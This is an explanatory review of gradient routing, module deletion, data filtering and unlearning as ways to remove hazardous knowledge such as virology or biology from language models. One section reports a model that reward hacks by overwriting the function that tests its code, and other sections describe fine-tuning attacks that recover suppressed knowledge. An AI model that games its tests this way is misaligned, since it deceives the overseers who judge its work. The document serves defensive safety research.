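The 2024 experiments used activation masks, which Cloud and colleagues built into Expand, Route, Ablate, a complete procedure for removing a capability. They developed it on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained to write simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, which made up a fifth of the training set. The remaining stories were the retain data.

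The Expand step added 64 neurons with random starting weights to the MLP in each of the first five layers. These 320 neurons formed the module.

In the Route step, they trained the whole network from scratch on all the stories. Tokens in retain stories updated both the original and the new neurons. Tokens in forget stories updated the new neurons as usual, but their gradients at the original neurons in those five layers were multiplied by a smaller number, which could be as low as −0.75. At that value, the updates pushed the original neurons toward predicting the token less accurately.

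The multiplier depended on how much more common a token was in forget stories than in retain stories. "Tree" occurred only in forget stories, so it got the full multiplier of −0.75. "The" was common in both, so its gradients were left unchanged. "Bird" occurred 73 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and 19 times in retain stories, so its multiplier was about 0.27. The scheme ignores context, so it would treat "tree" the same way in a story about a family tree. Cloud and colleagues say that some problems may need labels that take whole passages into account.

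In the Ablate step, they deleted the new neurons. They then fine-tuned the remaining network on 64 retain stories and kept the version with the lowest loss, which usually came within two steps.

Cloud and colleagues chose MLP neurons partly because earlier research had found factual knowledge there. They also tried routing to attention heads, but deleting the heads afterwards badly hurt performance on retain data. There is no formula for such choices, which they compare to designing an architecture, where people rely on intuition and small trial runs. For example, the module has to be large enough for the material that developers route to it, and the rest of the network has to work without it.

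The procedure ends with fine-tuning because of that last requirement. The new neurons were also active on retain stories throughout the Route step, so the other neurons could come to depend on them.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the procedure so that the network learns during training to work without the module. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), masks parameters instead of activations, in every transformer block. In each block of their largest model, which had 254 million parameters, the module was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

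SGTM uses a classifier to divide the training data into three groups. Examples that the classifier confidently identifies as forget data or retain data get that label, and the rest remain unlabelled.

| Data | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Whole network | Only the module |
| Retain | Module switched off | Only the rest of the network |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

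For forget data, the program computes all the gradients and sets those outside the module to zero. It trains on unlabelled data as usual. For retain data, it temporarily sets the module's parameters to zero before the forward pass, so the rest of the network must make the prediction without the module.

Regularly training with the module off prepares the network for the module's removal from the finished model, because the other weights learn to predict ordinary text without it. Without this training, removing the module can change the network's answers. In the two-unit network, for example, if the first unit were the module, deleting it would change the output from −1 to −3, because v₁ and v₂ had only ever produced an answer together. Switching the module off also prevents retain data from updating it. When all its weights are zero, its activations and gradients are zero too, so no separate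 gradient mask is necessary.

A labelling mistake does the most harm in the retain data, because the network trains on that data without the module. If a virology article ends up there, the rest of the network has to learn its content. If the same article is unlabelled, the module is active and can learn some of the virology. *Selective modularity* therefore advises caution about training without the module when labels are imperfect. In an experiment on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues put only 10% of the non-biology articles in the retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

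SGTM fits the definition of mechanistic supervision less neatly than the original method because it changes the forward pass. The network is still trained to predict the next token, but on retain data the loss measures how well it does this without its module. The labels therefore affect what training optimizes as well as where the network learns.

Shilov and colleagues also used the Wikipedia task to compare masking methods. Given the same total computation, a model trained with the 2024 activation masks reached losses similar to those a model trained on filtered data had only 20% of the way through its training. The 2024 version also masked fewer layers, so this gap doesn't isolate the harm that activation masks do. A narrower comparison tested the first side effect in the two-unit example. When Shilov and colleagues used SGTM but let all data train the weights that carry signals out of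 the neurons and attention heads, like v₂, the model did better on general topics, but it kept more biology knowledge than standard SGTM did at the same level of general performance.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) studies how to isolate text that a model memorizes. One experiment separates examples by how often they occur. Repeated examples update one block of neurons in each MLP, and examples that occur only once update the rest. The trainer needs to know only whether the model has seen a text before, not what it is about. The researchers tried reserving 5%, 10% and 30% of the neurons for repeated text.

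*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies gradient masking to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token. The goal is to move hazardous knowledge that the model already has into a set of removable experts. Hazardous text updates only those experts and the routers, and general text updates only the original experts and the routers. On general text, the program also sets the router's scores for the removable experts to minus infinity, so the router can never pick them. This has the same purpose as switching off the module in SGTM.

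The paper argues that hazardous knowledge in the original experts will then decay, because training no longer supports it. But the procedure freezes the attention layers, the embeddings and any experts that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge in those parts will stay there. Routing from the start of training avoids this problem, because the knowledge has not yet formed anywhere.

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

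The first demonstration in the 2024 paper was much simpler than any of these language models. Edmund Mills had worked on a precursor to it, controlling what a digit network represents, before the team invented gradient routing.

The network was an autoencoder. Its encoder compressed a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit into a code of 32 numbers, and its decoder rebuilt the picture from the code. The pictures came from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images. Cloud and colleagues wanted the first 16 numbers to describe only the digits 0 to 4 and the last 16 to describe only 5 to 9, a separation that an ordinary autoencoder does not make.

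They trained on all ten digits and put a stop-gradient mask on the code. A picture of a 3 could change the encoder only through the first 16 numbers of the code, and a picture of an 8 only through the last 16. They also had to penalize large values in the code, because otherwise the halves did not separate cleanly.

The decoder could rebuild every digit from the full code, but that doesn't show which half held the information about each digit. Even if the decoder used only the first half to draw a 3, the second half might also contain information about the 3. Cloud and colleagues therefore trained new decoders, which they called certificates, to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the code, without changing the code itself.

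The certificate for the second half had an average pixel error of 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9, and 0.32 on 0 to 4. Its pictures of the lower digits were all nearly the same, so it could extract almost nothing from its half of the code that distinguished them. When Cloud and colleagues kept the penalties but removed the routing, the error was 0.13 for both groups. The masks therefore divided the digits between the halves, though they needed the penalty's help. The team also split the code into ten parts, one for each digit.

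The certificates make this a stronger test than checking only the original decoder, but they cannot prove that the information is gone, only that one kind of decoder, trained in one way, could not recover it. The experiment also had a correct label for every picture, which developers will not have for a trillion tokens of web text. A network can also learn such a code without gradient routing. An autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9, with a penalty but no masks, had errors of 0.11 on those digits and 0.27 on the others. Routing, however, produced a single network that could handle all ten digits and still keep the two groups apart.

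### Routing one word to one dimension

In the second demonstration, Cloud and colleagues labelled a single token. They trained a transformer with 303 million parameters and 20 layers on educational web pages. Whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 at every dimension of the residual stream except the first. For all other tokens, they let the gradient through every dimension, including the first.

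After training, they looked at the output layer, which has a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and measured how closely each list lined up with the first dimension. "California" was the closest match. The next closest were two variants of the word, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, although none of these states had a mask. Features that help predict "California" probably help predict other place names. The 300 closest tokens also included "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", and some with no obvious link to California, such as "Kerala", "timeout" and "villain".

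The researchers then tried to steer the model by subtracting 30 from the first dimension after layer 10 while it wrote. Four of the five steered samples they printed mentioned California, and one of these began, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." The fifth was about the nervous system. None of the five samples written without steering mentioned California. The dimension clearly affects what the model writes, but five samples are too few to show how reliably.

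It is less clear how much the routing changed the network's organization. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar lists of numbers in the output layer of an ordinary model too. If the mask lines up "California" with the first dimension, "Oregon" and "Texas" might also line up with it because their lists were already similar to California's. *Selective modularity* raises the broader question of when gradient routing changes a network's internal structure and when it only selects one of several equivalent arrangements, just as rotating a map doesn't change the distances between towns.

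The demonstration also doesn't show that the model's knowledge of California was confined to the first dimension. Sentences about Sacramento or Hollywood could teach the network about the state without containing the labelled token, and their gradients could update every parameter. To measure how much of the knowledge was in the first dimension, the researchers would have had to delete it and then test the model on facts about California.

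## How a few labelled examples draw related learning into the same module

When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one dimension of a language model, "Oregon" and "Texas" also aligned with that dimension, though neither had a mask. They call this kind of effect absorption. A module trained on some labelled examples tends to take up learning from related unlabelled ones.

If absorption is reliable, it gives developers a reason to use gradient routing instead of just filtering out the articles they can label as virology. No classifier finds every such article, and a network trained on the filtered dataset still learns from the ones that were missed. With absorption, much of what the network learns from the missed articles would be stored in the module, where the developer could delete it too.

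### Three steps and a network of two weights

*Gradient Routing* proposes that absorption happens in three steps:

1. Training on labelled examples gives the module a feature that is useful for a broader set of examples.
2. The module is also active when the network trains on related unlabelled examples, so the feature improves those predictions and reduces the error.
3. The gradient depends on the error that remains, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same feature.

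*Selective modularity* defines absorption by the last step alone, in which an existing feature prevents a training update from creating another version of that feature elsewhere.

A network with two weights is enough to show this:

$$\text{prediction} = (a + b)\,x$$

Here the weight a belongs to the shared part of the network, and the weight b is the module. Both start at 0. Every example has x = 1 and a correct answer of y = 1. The loss is ½(y − prediction)² and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step adds half of the remaining error to each weight it updates. Labelled examples update only b, and unlabelled examples update both weights.

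| Example | Error before the step | a after | b after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The prediction is now exactly 1, so learning stops, however many unlabelled examples follow. If the developers delete b, the network predicts 0.125.

Filtering out the labelled examples instead, without ever adding b, would have removed only those examples' influence. The unlabelled examples would still have trained a, now on its own, and it would have reached 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two, and kept approaching 1.

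The module has to be on when the network trains on unlabelled examples. If b is off during the forward pass, the prediction is just ax. The first unlabelled example then produces an error of 1 no matter what b has learned, and a approaches 1 as it would under filtering. *Selective modularity* warns about this problem with gates, which are components that turn a module up or down for each input. If a gate shuts the module off on harmful text, the rest of the network learns that text.

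The example overstates how well absorption works in one way, because the labelled examples come first. If the unlabelled one had come first, a and b would each have jumped to 0.5, leaving nothing to learn. Real training mixes the two kinds. With half of the examples labelled and very small steps, b would grow twice as fast as a, and a would end at about one third. That is much better than 1, but still a lot of leftover knowledge.

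Real networks might do better than this because, as Cloud and colleagues suggest, absorption may strengthen the features that cause it. A signal usually passes through one weight on its way into a neuron and another on its way out, so a more realistic version replaces a with the product a₁a₂ and b with b₁b₂. The gradient for b₁ is then proportional to b₂. If labelled examples have already raised both module weights to 0.8 while both shared weights are still at 0.1, the error is 0.35, and the next unlabelled example, with no mask applied, raises each module weight by 0.14 and each shared weight by less than 0.02.

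### Forest stories with missing labels

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on the children's stories they had used to develop Expand, Route, Ablate. They labelled only a random share of the stories about trees and forests, and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They trained at least five models for each setting.

The team compared routing with three other methods. Data filtering trained a new model without the labelled forest stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tuned a model trained on all the data until the labelled stories produced scrambled internal activity. DEMix replaced every MLP with two experts, one for forget data and one for retain data, and the team deleted the forget experts after training.

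The team fine-tuned each finished model on 64 forest stories to see how much it would relearn. When all the forest stories had labels, the filtered model relearned the least. RMU caused the highest loss on forest stories at first, but the retraining undid most of its effect. When some labels were missing, routing beat the other three methods both before and after the retraining.

DEMix did worst, and the way it failed supports the proposed mechanism. When any labels were missing, the model predicted forest stories better after the team deleted the forget experts than before. Those experts had trained only on the labelled forest stories. The retain experts had trained on everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories, while the forget experts were off. This is the case in which b is off, and the forget experts absorbed nothing from the unlabelled stories.

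Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. Some of routing's advantage over filtering may not come from absorption. A filtered model is never trained on the labelled stories, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate used them to push the original neurons away from predicting words such as "tree" by reversing some of those neurons' gradients. A model trained to avoid forest words would do badly on unlabelled forest stories even if its module had absorbed nothing.

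Cloud and colleagues also worried about this "internal tug of war". In preliminary measurements, they compared the routed model with one trained only on retain stories. If suppression were the main cause, the routed model should have been especially bad at the words they had routed. It was better at those words than the comparison model, and worse at the other words in forest stories. This counts against suppression, but absorption doesn't fully explain it either. After successful removal, a model should perform about as well as one that never saw the material. The routed model did worse than that on the other words, and general damage seems a more likely reason. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing barely changed its losses, which rules out the trivial explanation that the deletion alone caused the harm.

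### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues ran a cleaner test with SGTM, which never reverses gradients and so doesn't train the network to avoid anything.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate about 466 million tokens of English children's stories into Spanish, for a total of 1.2 billion tokens, and tried to train a model that would know only English once they deleted its module. The largest model had 64 million parameters. The module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. A quarter of the English stories had a retain label and the rest had none. The researchers then removed the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories, so those stories trained the whole network, as the unlabelled English stories did.

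When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the filtered model learned from them and its loss on Spanish fell quickly. With SGTM, the loss fell much more slowly. At every error rate above zero, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish ability than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing. When 1% of the Spanish stories lacked labels, SGTM produced a model almost as poor at Spanish as one trained without any.

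SGTM also made the model worse at English than filtering did. With 1% of the labels missing, its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. A weaker model will usually be worse at both languages, so Shilov and colleagues also compared the two models at points in training where their English losses were equal. SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss.

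To express the result in more meaningful units than loss, they defined leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give the same loss in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

To get the numerator of the leakage ratio, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. When a fifth of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish loss was about the same as that of an ordinary model trained on around 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token it misses trains the network normally.

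In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish data was unlabelled. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, across four sizes, even though the module kept the same number of heads and neurons and so made up a smaller share of the larger models. This is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny by commercial standards, and the larger models also had more training data.

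The figure of 965,000 may be too low. Deleting a module can make the model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the model retains the underlying knowledge. In their main comparison, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary after training. They left the correction out of the leakage measurements to make models of different sizes easier to compare, so some of the Spanish loss in those measurements may not reflect missing knowledge. However, the correction would have to make an enormous difference to bring leakage close to 1, and SGTM also beat filtering in the corrected comparison.

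In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found that a routed model lost more of the unwanted capability than a filtered one when half the labels were missing.

### Where the updates go

These experiments show that modules take up much of what unlabelled examples teach. They don't show that this happens through the three proposed steps.

To look for the mechanism, Shilov and colleagues took an SGTM model from the bilingual experiment, gave it new stories in both languages with no masks, and used the gradients to measure how strongly each story would update each part of the network. Because the module is small, they divided the size of each part's gradient by the size of its parameters.

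Relative to their sizes, the module got larger updates than the rest of the network from Spanish stories and smaller updates from English stories. The module also got much larger updates from Spanish than from English, as the self-reinforcing version of absorption predicts. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the mechanism "indeed emerges in practice".

The evidence is weaker than that because this model was trained with perfect labels, so every Spanish story had gone to the module from the start. The measurement shows that a finished Spanish module attracts further Spanish updates, but not that a module forms the same way when a fifth of the labels are missing and the rest of the network is learning Spanish at the same time.

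The rest of the network also received unexpectedly large updates from Spanish stories, nearly as large as those from English ones. If the size of an update determined how much Spanish it taught, a lot of Spanish should have leaked, but very little did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. For example, a Spanish story might mostly adjust what the network knows about plots and characters, which is useful in both languages. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it. A more direct test of the third step would be to compare the gradients that Spanish stories produce in the rest of the network with the module on and off. If the module weakens the gradients that teach Spanish, switching it off should make them much stronger.

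Roland and colleagues attribute their own result to absorption but say they have not investigated it directly. *Selective modularity* lists basic questions about absorption that were open in 2025, including whether absorbing features reinforce themselves and whether the same features get absorbed together every time training is repeated. The second question matters for safety because, if a module absorbed hazardous chemistry along with virology in one training run but not in the next, developers could not rely on what they had learned from an earlier model.

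### Labels that are missing in a pattern

In both story experiments, the unlabelled examples were much like the labelled ones, but real classifiers make systematic errors. For example, one might recognize virology in journal articles but miss it in forum posts full of slang.

Suppose the two-weight network has a second input, z, which the missed examples depend on and which is 0 in every labelled example. This input has its own weights, c in the shared part and d in the module. However well the labelled examples have trained b, c and d are still 0 before the first missed example, and training on that example raises each to 0.5. When the developers delete the module, c remains, so the network keeps half of what it learned from the example. Absorption therefore works only to the extent that the missed examples use features that the module has already learned.

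Some evidence suggests that unlabelled data often overlaps enough with labelled data to be learned in the same module. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "herpes" and "vaccine", to one module. Deleting that module also made the model worse at predicting the other words in virology papers. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing with monitors that never flag certain forms of misbehaviour, and report that it suppressed those forms as well. Developers can't tell in advance from either result whether the particular cases their labels miss overlap enough with the labelled data.

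### Examples flagged by mistake

A classifier can also flag harmless text. Under SGTM, a harmless story with a forget label trains only the module, so when the developers delete the module, the network loses whatever it learned from that story. Absorption could make this worse, because a module that has learned some English from wrongly flagged stories might absorb more English from unlabelled ones.

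In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues varied how often the classifier missed Spanish stories and how often it wrongly flagged English ones. SGTM generally removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. SGTM was worse at English than filtering for most combinations of errors, but the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse. One likely reason is that filtering discards every English story the classifier flags, so the filtered model trains for fewer steps.

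This test favoured SGTM because a tenth of the English stories always had a correct retain label, which guaranteed that some English would survive the deletion. A developer whose retain labels also contain mistakes would have less protection against losing knowledge they want to keep.

### Replacing the labels with a steering vector

If a module can absorb so much related learning, it might need hardly any labels. In 2026 one researcher tried to replace the labels with a steering vector, the average difference between a network's internal activity on two kinds of text. The unwanted behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. A model with 4 billion parameters had to solve programming problems and could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its answers.

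The researcher built the vector from about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions. During training, solutions that matched the vector updated a removable adapter, a small set of extra weights. At first this seemed to work. The model cheated on 32% of test problems after ordinary training, and on none after the researcher used routing and then deleted the adapter.

The researcher then tried a vector built from a contrast between vampires and werewolves, which also reduced cheating to zero. A random direction reduced it to 9%.

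The cause was a shortcut in the setup. To save time, the researcher had added four cheating solutions from another source to every batch for the first 30 steps, but no honest solutions from that source. The vectors could therefore separate the model's own writing from somebody else's instead of detecting cheating. Without the shortcut, no steering vector was a good classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes false alarms more than misses, the best one scored 0.45 and the vampire vector scored 0.37. A classifier of the same simple kind, fitted to the true labels, scored 0.69.

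In a last attempt, the researcher used no classifier. Two adapters started with weights pointing in opposite directions, one toward cheating and the other toward honest solutions, in the hope that the first would absorb the cheating as the model learned it. The trained model cheated 53% of the time with both adapters on, and 19.5% of the time after the researcher reset the first one. But when the researcher swapped the starting directions, and so kept the adapter that had started toward cheating, the final model cheated only 22% of the time. With 32 test problems, 19.5% and 22% are hard to tell apart, so the starting direction may have had little to do with the improvement.

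## Removing knowledge by deleting the module that holds it

Developers who route hazardous knowledge into a module usually plan to delete the module before they release the model. They then need to find out whether the network has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it. Cloud and colleagues use the term "robust unlearning" only for models that lack the internal mechanisms for a task, not for models that merely perform badly at it.

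### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses still knows about viruses, and a cleverly worded prompt may get the answers out of it. If the developers have published the weights, anyone can also fine-tune the refusals away. A small network shows why further training helps to tell suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. Suppose the network answers 100 questions:

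$$\text{answer}_i = g\,k_i$$

The weight k_i stores the fact needed to answer question i, and all the facts reach the output through the shared weight g. The correct answer to every question is 1. In a network whose developers have suppressed the knowledge, every k_i is still 1 but g is 0. In a network that never learned the facts, every k_i is 0 and g is 1. Both networks answer 0 to every question.

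An attacker now takes one training step on the first question alone, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. In the suppressed network, g rises to 0.5, and so do all 100 answers. In the ignorant network, only k₁ rises to 0.5, and the other 99 answers stay at 0.

Researchers do something similar with language models. They fine-tune a model on some of the forbidden material and measure how much it needs to match an ordinary model on other material of that kind. Real facts are less independent than the ones in this example, because learning about one virus makes the next easier to learn. Even a model without the knowledge will therefore improve on facts the attacker never showed it, so the speed of relearning means little without a comparison, ideally with a model that never trained on the material.

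### Filtering out the data

Data filtering provides that comparison and is also the most obvious alternative to gradient routing. Its weak point is the classifier that decides which data to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model pick technical terms out of 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and then check each term, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. In a test it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list included "coronaviruses" and "antimicrobial surfaces", so the filter could easily have flagged a harmless news article about hospital hygiene during a pandemic. On its own, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the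 documents in the main training set.

About a third of the documents in that test were hazardous, far more than on the web, so 44% is not a good estimate of the filter's precision on real training data. When a second classifier checked the flagged documents and rejected only those it rated more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed just 0.94% of the documents, which gives a better idea of how much harmless text it removed.

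The false alarms did little measurable harm. With the blocklist alone, the average score on general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the model on four-option questions about hazardous biology, having it rate each answer separately. Filtering lowered its accuracy from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. Even their most elaborate filter added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

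Missed documents may be a more serious problem. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could teach them something dangerous. They cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. On this view, classifiers have to become more accurate as models get larger.

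The evidence on ordinary text supports the opposite conclusion. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Besides filtering whole documents, they filtered individual tokens, so that a mostly harmless article lost only its medical phrases. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model got no gradient from predicting them. In the other, a blank marker also replaced those tokens.

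Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with blank markers predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered an open question with the false statement that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

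These classifiers made ordinary mistakes, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that filtering must get worse with scale. It doesn't rule out problems in much larger models, or from documents written to get past a filter. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering is highly sensitive to label errors, but that a poor classifier can still work well if developers lower its threshold, accept more false alarms and train for long enough.

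Removing medicine with blank markers made the model easier to control, even though a model that knows nothing about medicine might not recognize a medical question it should refuse. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse other requests. The document-filtered model refused medical questions and other requests at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model refuses medical questions easily because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models were worse than ordinary ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

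Filtering training data seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge.

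### Unlearning after training

Post-hoc unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, but it tends to leave the knowledge in place. RMU, for example, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction at one chosen layer, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. When Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a 16-layer model, it changed MLP weights in only three layers. Most of what the other 13 had learned was presumably still there, so an attacker only had to repair the damage.

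Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering by fine-tuning their models on medical papers. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blank markers needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, so RMU's disadvantage against document filtering was small in this experiment.

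The most convincing evidence that such methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it comes from fine-tuning on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which resembles RMU and trains small sets of extra weights to scramble a model's processing of hazardous text. When they fine-tuned the protected model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology, it quickly regained its ability to answer questions about that biology. Filtered models trained on the same articles did not improve, so the articles cannot have taught the answers, and the knowledge must have been in the protected model all along.

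### The virology experiment of 2024

The first attempt to delete a hazardous subject from a fairly large routed model was crude. Cloud and colleagues had routed 20 virology tokens in their 0.7-billion-parameter model to a module of 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology papers by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary web pages by 1.94, because the rest of the network had come to depend on the module.

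They repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary pages, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two papers. At its best, the retrained model's loss on virology was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary pages. A rise of 0.18 means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability, on geometric average. However, retraining on two papers is a very weak attack, and the experiment had no filtered model for comparison. *Selective modularity* describes the team's fuller comparison, on children's stories, as artificial and limited to a few rival methods.

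### Taking biology out of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran a much stronger test in 2025 with SGTM, their version of gradient routing. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article a single label, the topic it scored highest. The forget data was the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens.

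The labels were already imperfect, so the researchers did not add label errors. An article about a disease might be labeled as medicine and still explain much biology. They therefore compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, where most of the remaining biology was likely to be. The researchers trained both filtered models for as many steps as the others, so the training included more text on other subjects.

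As in the bilingual experiment, the researchers compared models at equal loss on the retain data. At any given loss on general topics, such as culture and history, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology than models trained with either filter. The same was true at any given loss on subjects related to biology. The final SGTM model was slightly worse on general topics than an ordinary model, a gap equivalent to about 5% of training compute.

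The table below gives the final results. The first two columns of figures show what fraction of the full training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Removal is successful if the figure is low for biology and high for related subjects. The last column gives the number of biology tokens each model needed to relearn the subject.

| Model | Biology | Related subjects | Biology tokens to relearn |
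|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 5% | 93% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | about 4% | 33% | 92 million |
| SGTM | about 1% | 62% | 92 million |
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 13 million |

SGTM retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter, yet it had the highest loss on biology. The researchers found moderately higher losses across many biology tokens, so a few extremely improbable words did not account for the result. They saw much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military articles as the forget data.

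For the relearning test, they fine-tuned all of each model's weights on a mixture of half biology and half other subjects until its biology loss matched an ordinary model's. Each step used 260,000 biology tokens. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 350 each. The original dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that number to catch up, and the RMU model about a tenth.

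On this test, SGTM was about as robust as filtering. It lasted only 25 steps longer than the weak filter. It lasted much longer than RMU, but Shilov and colleagues report only one RMU setting, and another setting or a newer unlearning method might have lasted longer.

SGTM might have relearned biology slowly just because it was a weaker model. To check this, the researchers used earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as good on general topics as the finished SGTM model. These came from step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one, out of nearly 9,700. When the researchers fine-tuned these checkpoints on the same mixture, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and its biology loss was higher than the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps.

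General weakness therefore does not explain the slow relearning. But SGTM's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's until the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that deletion removed some of the biology only superficially. That also makes SGTM's higher biology loss less impressive, because a loss well above a filtered model's may reflect damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) therefore stop unlearning soon after the loss on biology passes a filtered model's.

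The relearning result has no known independent replication. Wybitul and colleagues came closest, though Wybitul was also an author of *Gradient Routing*. They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia, with ordinary training first and SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. They then applied three post-hoc unlearning methods to each complete model, without deleting the module, and measured how much each method damaged the model's knowledge of other subjects.

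Unlearning biology did less damage to performance on other subjects in models with more SGTM training. When unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, the damage to models with at least 60% SGTM was about a quarter of the damage to the ordinary model under RMU and one other method. Under the third method, the damage to the ordinary model was only 1.3 times as large, and the error ranges overlapped. With more SGTM training, the network's internal activity on biology articles also differed more from its activity on other articles, with the largest change between 40% and 60% SGTM. So routing seems to separate biology from other subjects throughout the network, even when it starts partway through training. Wybitul and colleagues caution that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, and they did not test whether the models could relearn what they had lost.

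### How much relearning speed proves

Fine-tuning can teach a model a subject as well as reveal hidden knowledge of it. A model that catches up after fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology could have learned the subject from that data, so catching up doesn't show that it contained any biology knowledge beforehand.

*Selective modularity* nonetheless treats robust removal as verifiable before release, because developers can attack the model themselves with strong methods such as fine-tuning. This is reasonable if they compare how quickly models relearn the removed subject. SGTM relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models, so whatever biology survived the deletion helped it little more than the biology that filtered models had picked up from other articles. The comparison cannot show that either model had no knowledge of biology. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned only on mixtures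 that were half biology. Fine-tuning on harmless text, as in the test of circuit breaking, would add useful evidence because it teaches none of the missing subject.

A network can also relearn slowly when it still holds the knowledge. Many language models have gates in their MLPs, which control how much of a signal gets through. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that makes later learning harder by pushing the inputs of selected gates so far below zero that the gates' response curve is almost flat. By the chain rule, the gradient through such a gate is then close to zero, so an attacker's fine-tuning can barely change the gate. In the network with 100 questions, this would be like keeping every k at 1 and making g very hard to change, so the network would relearn slowly even though it still held every fact.

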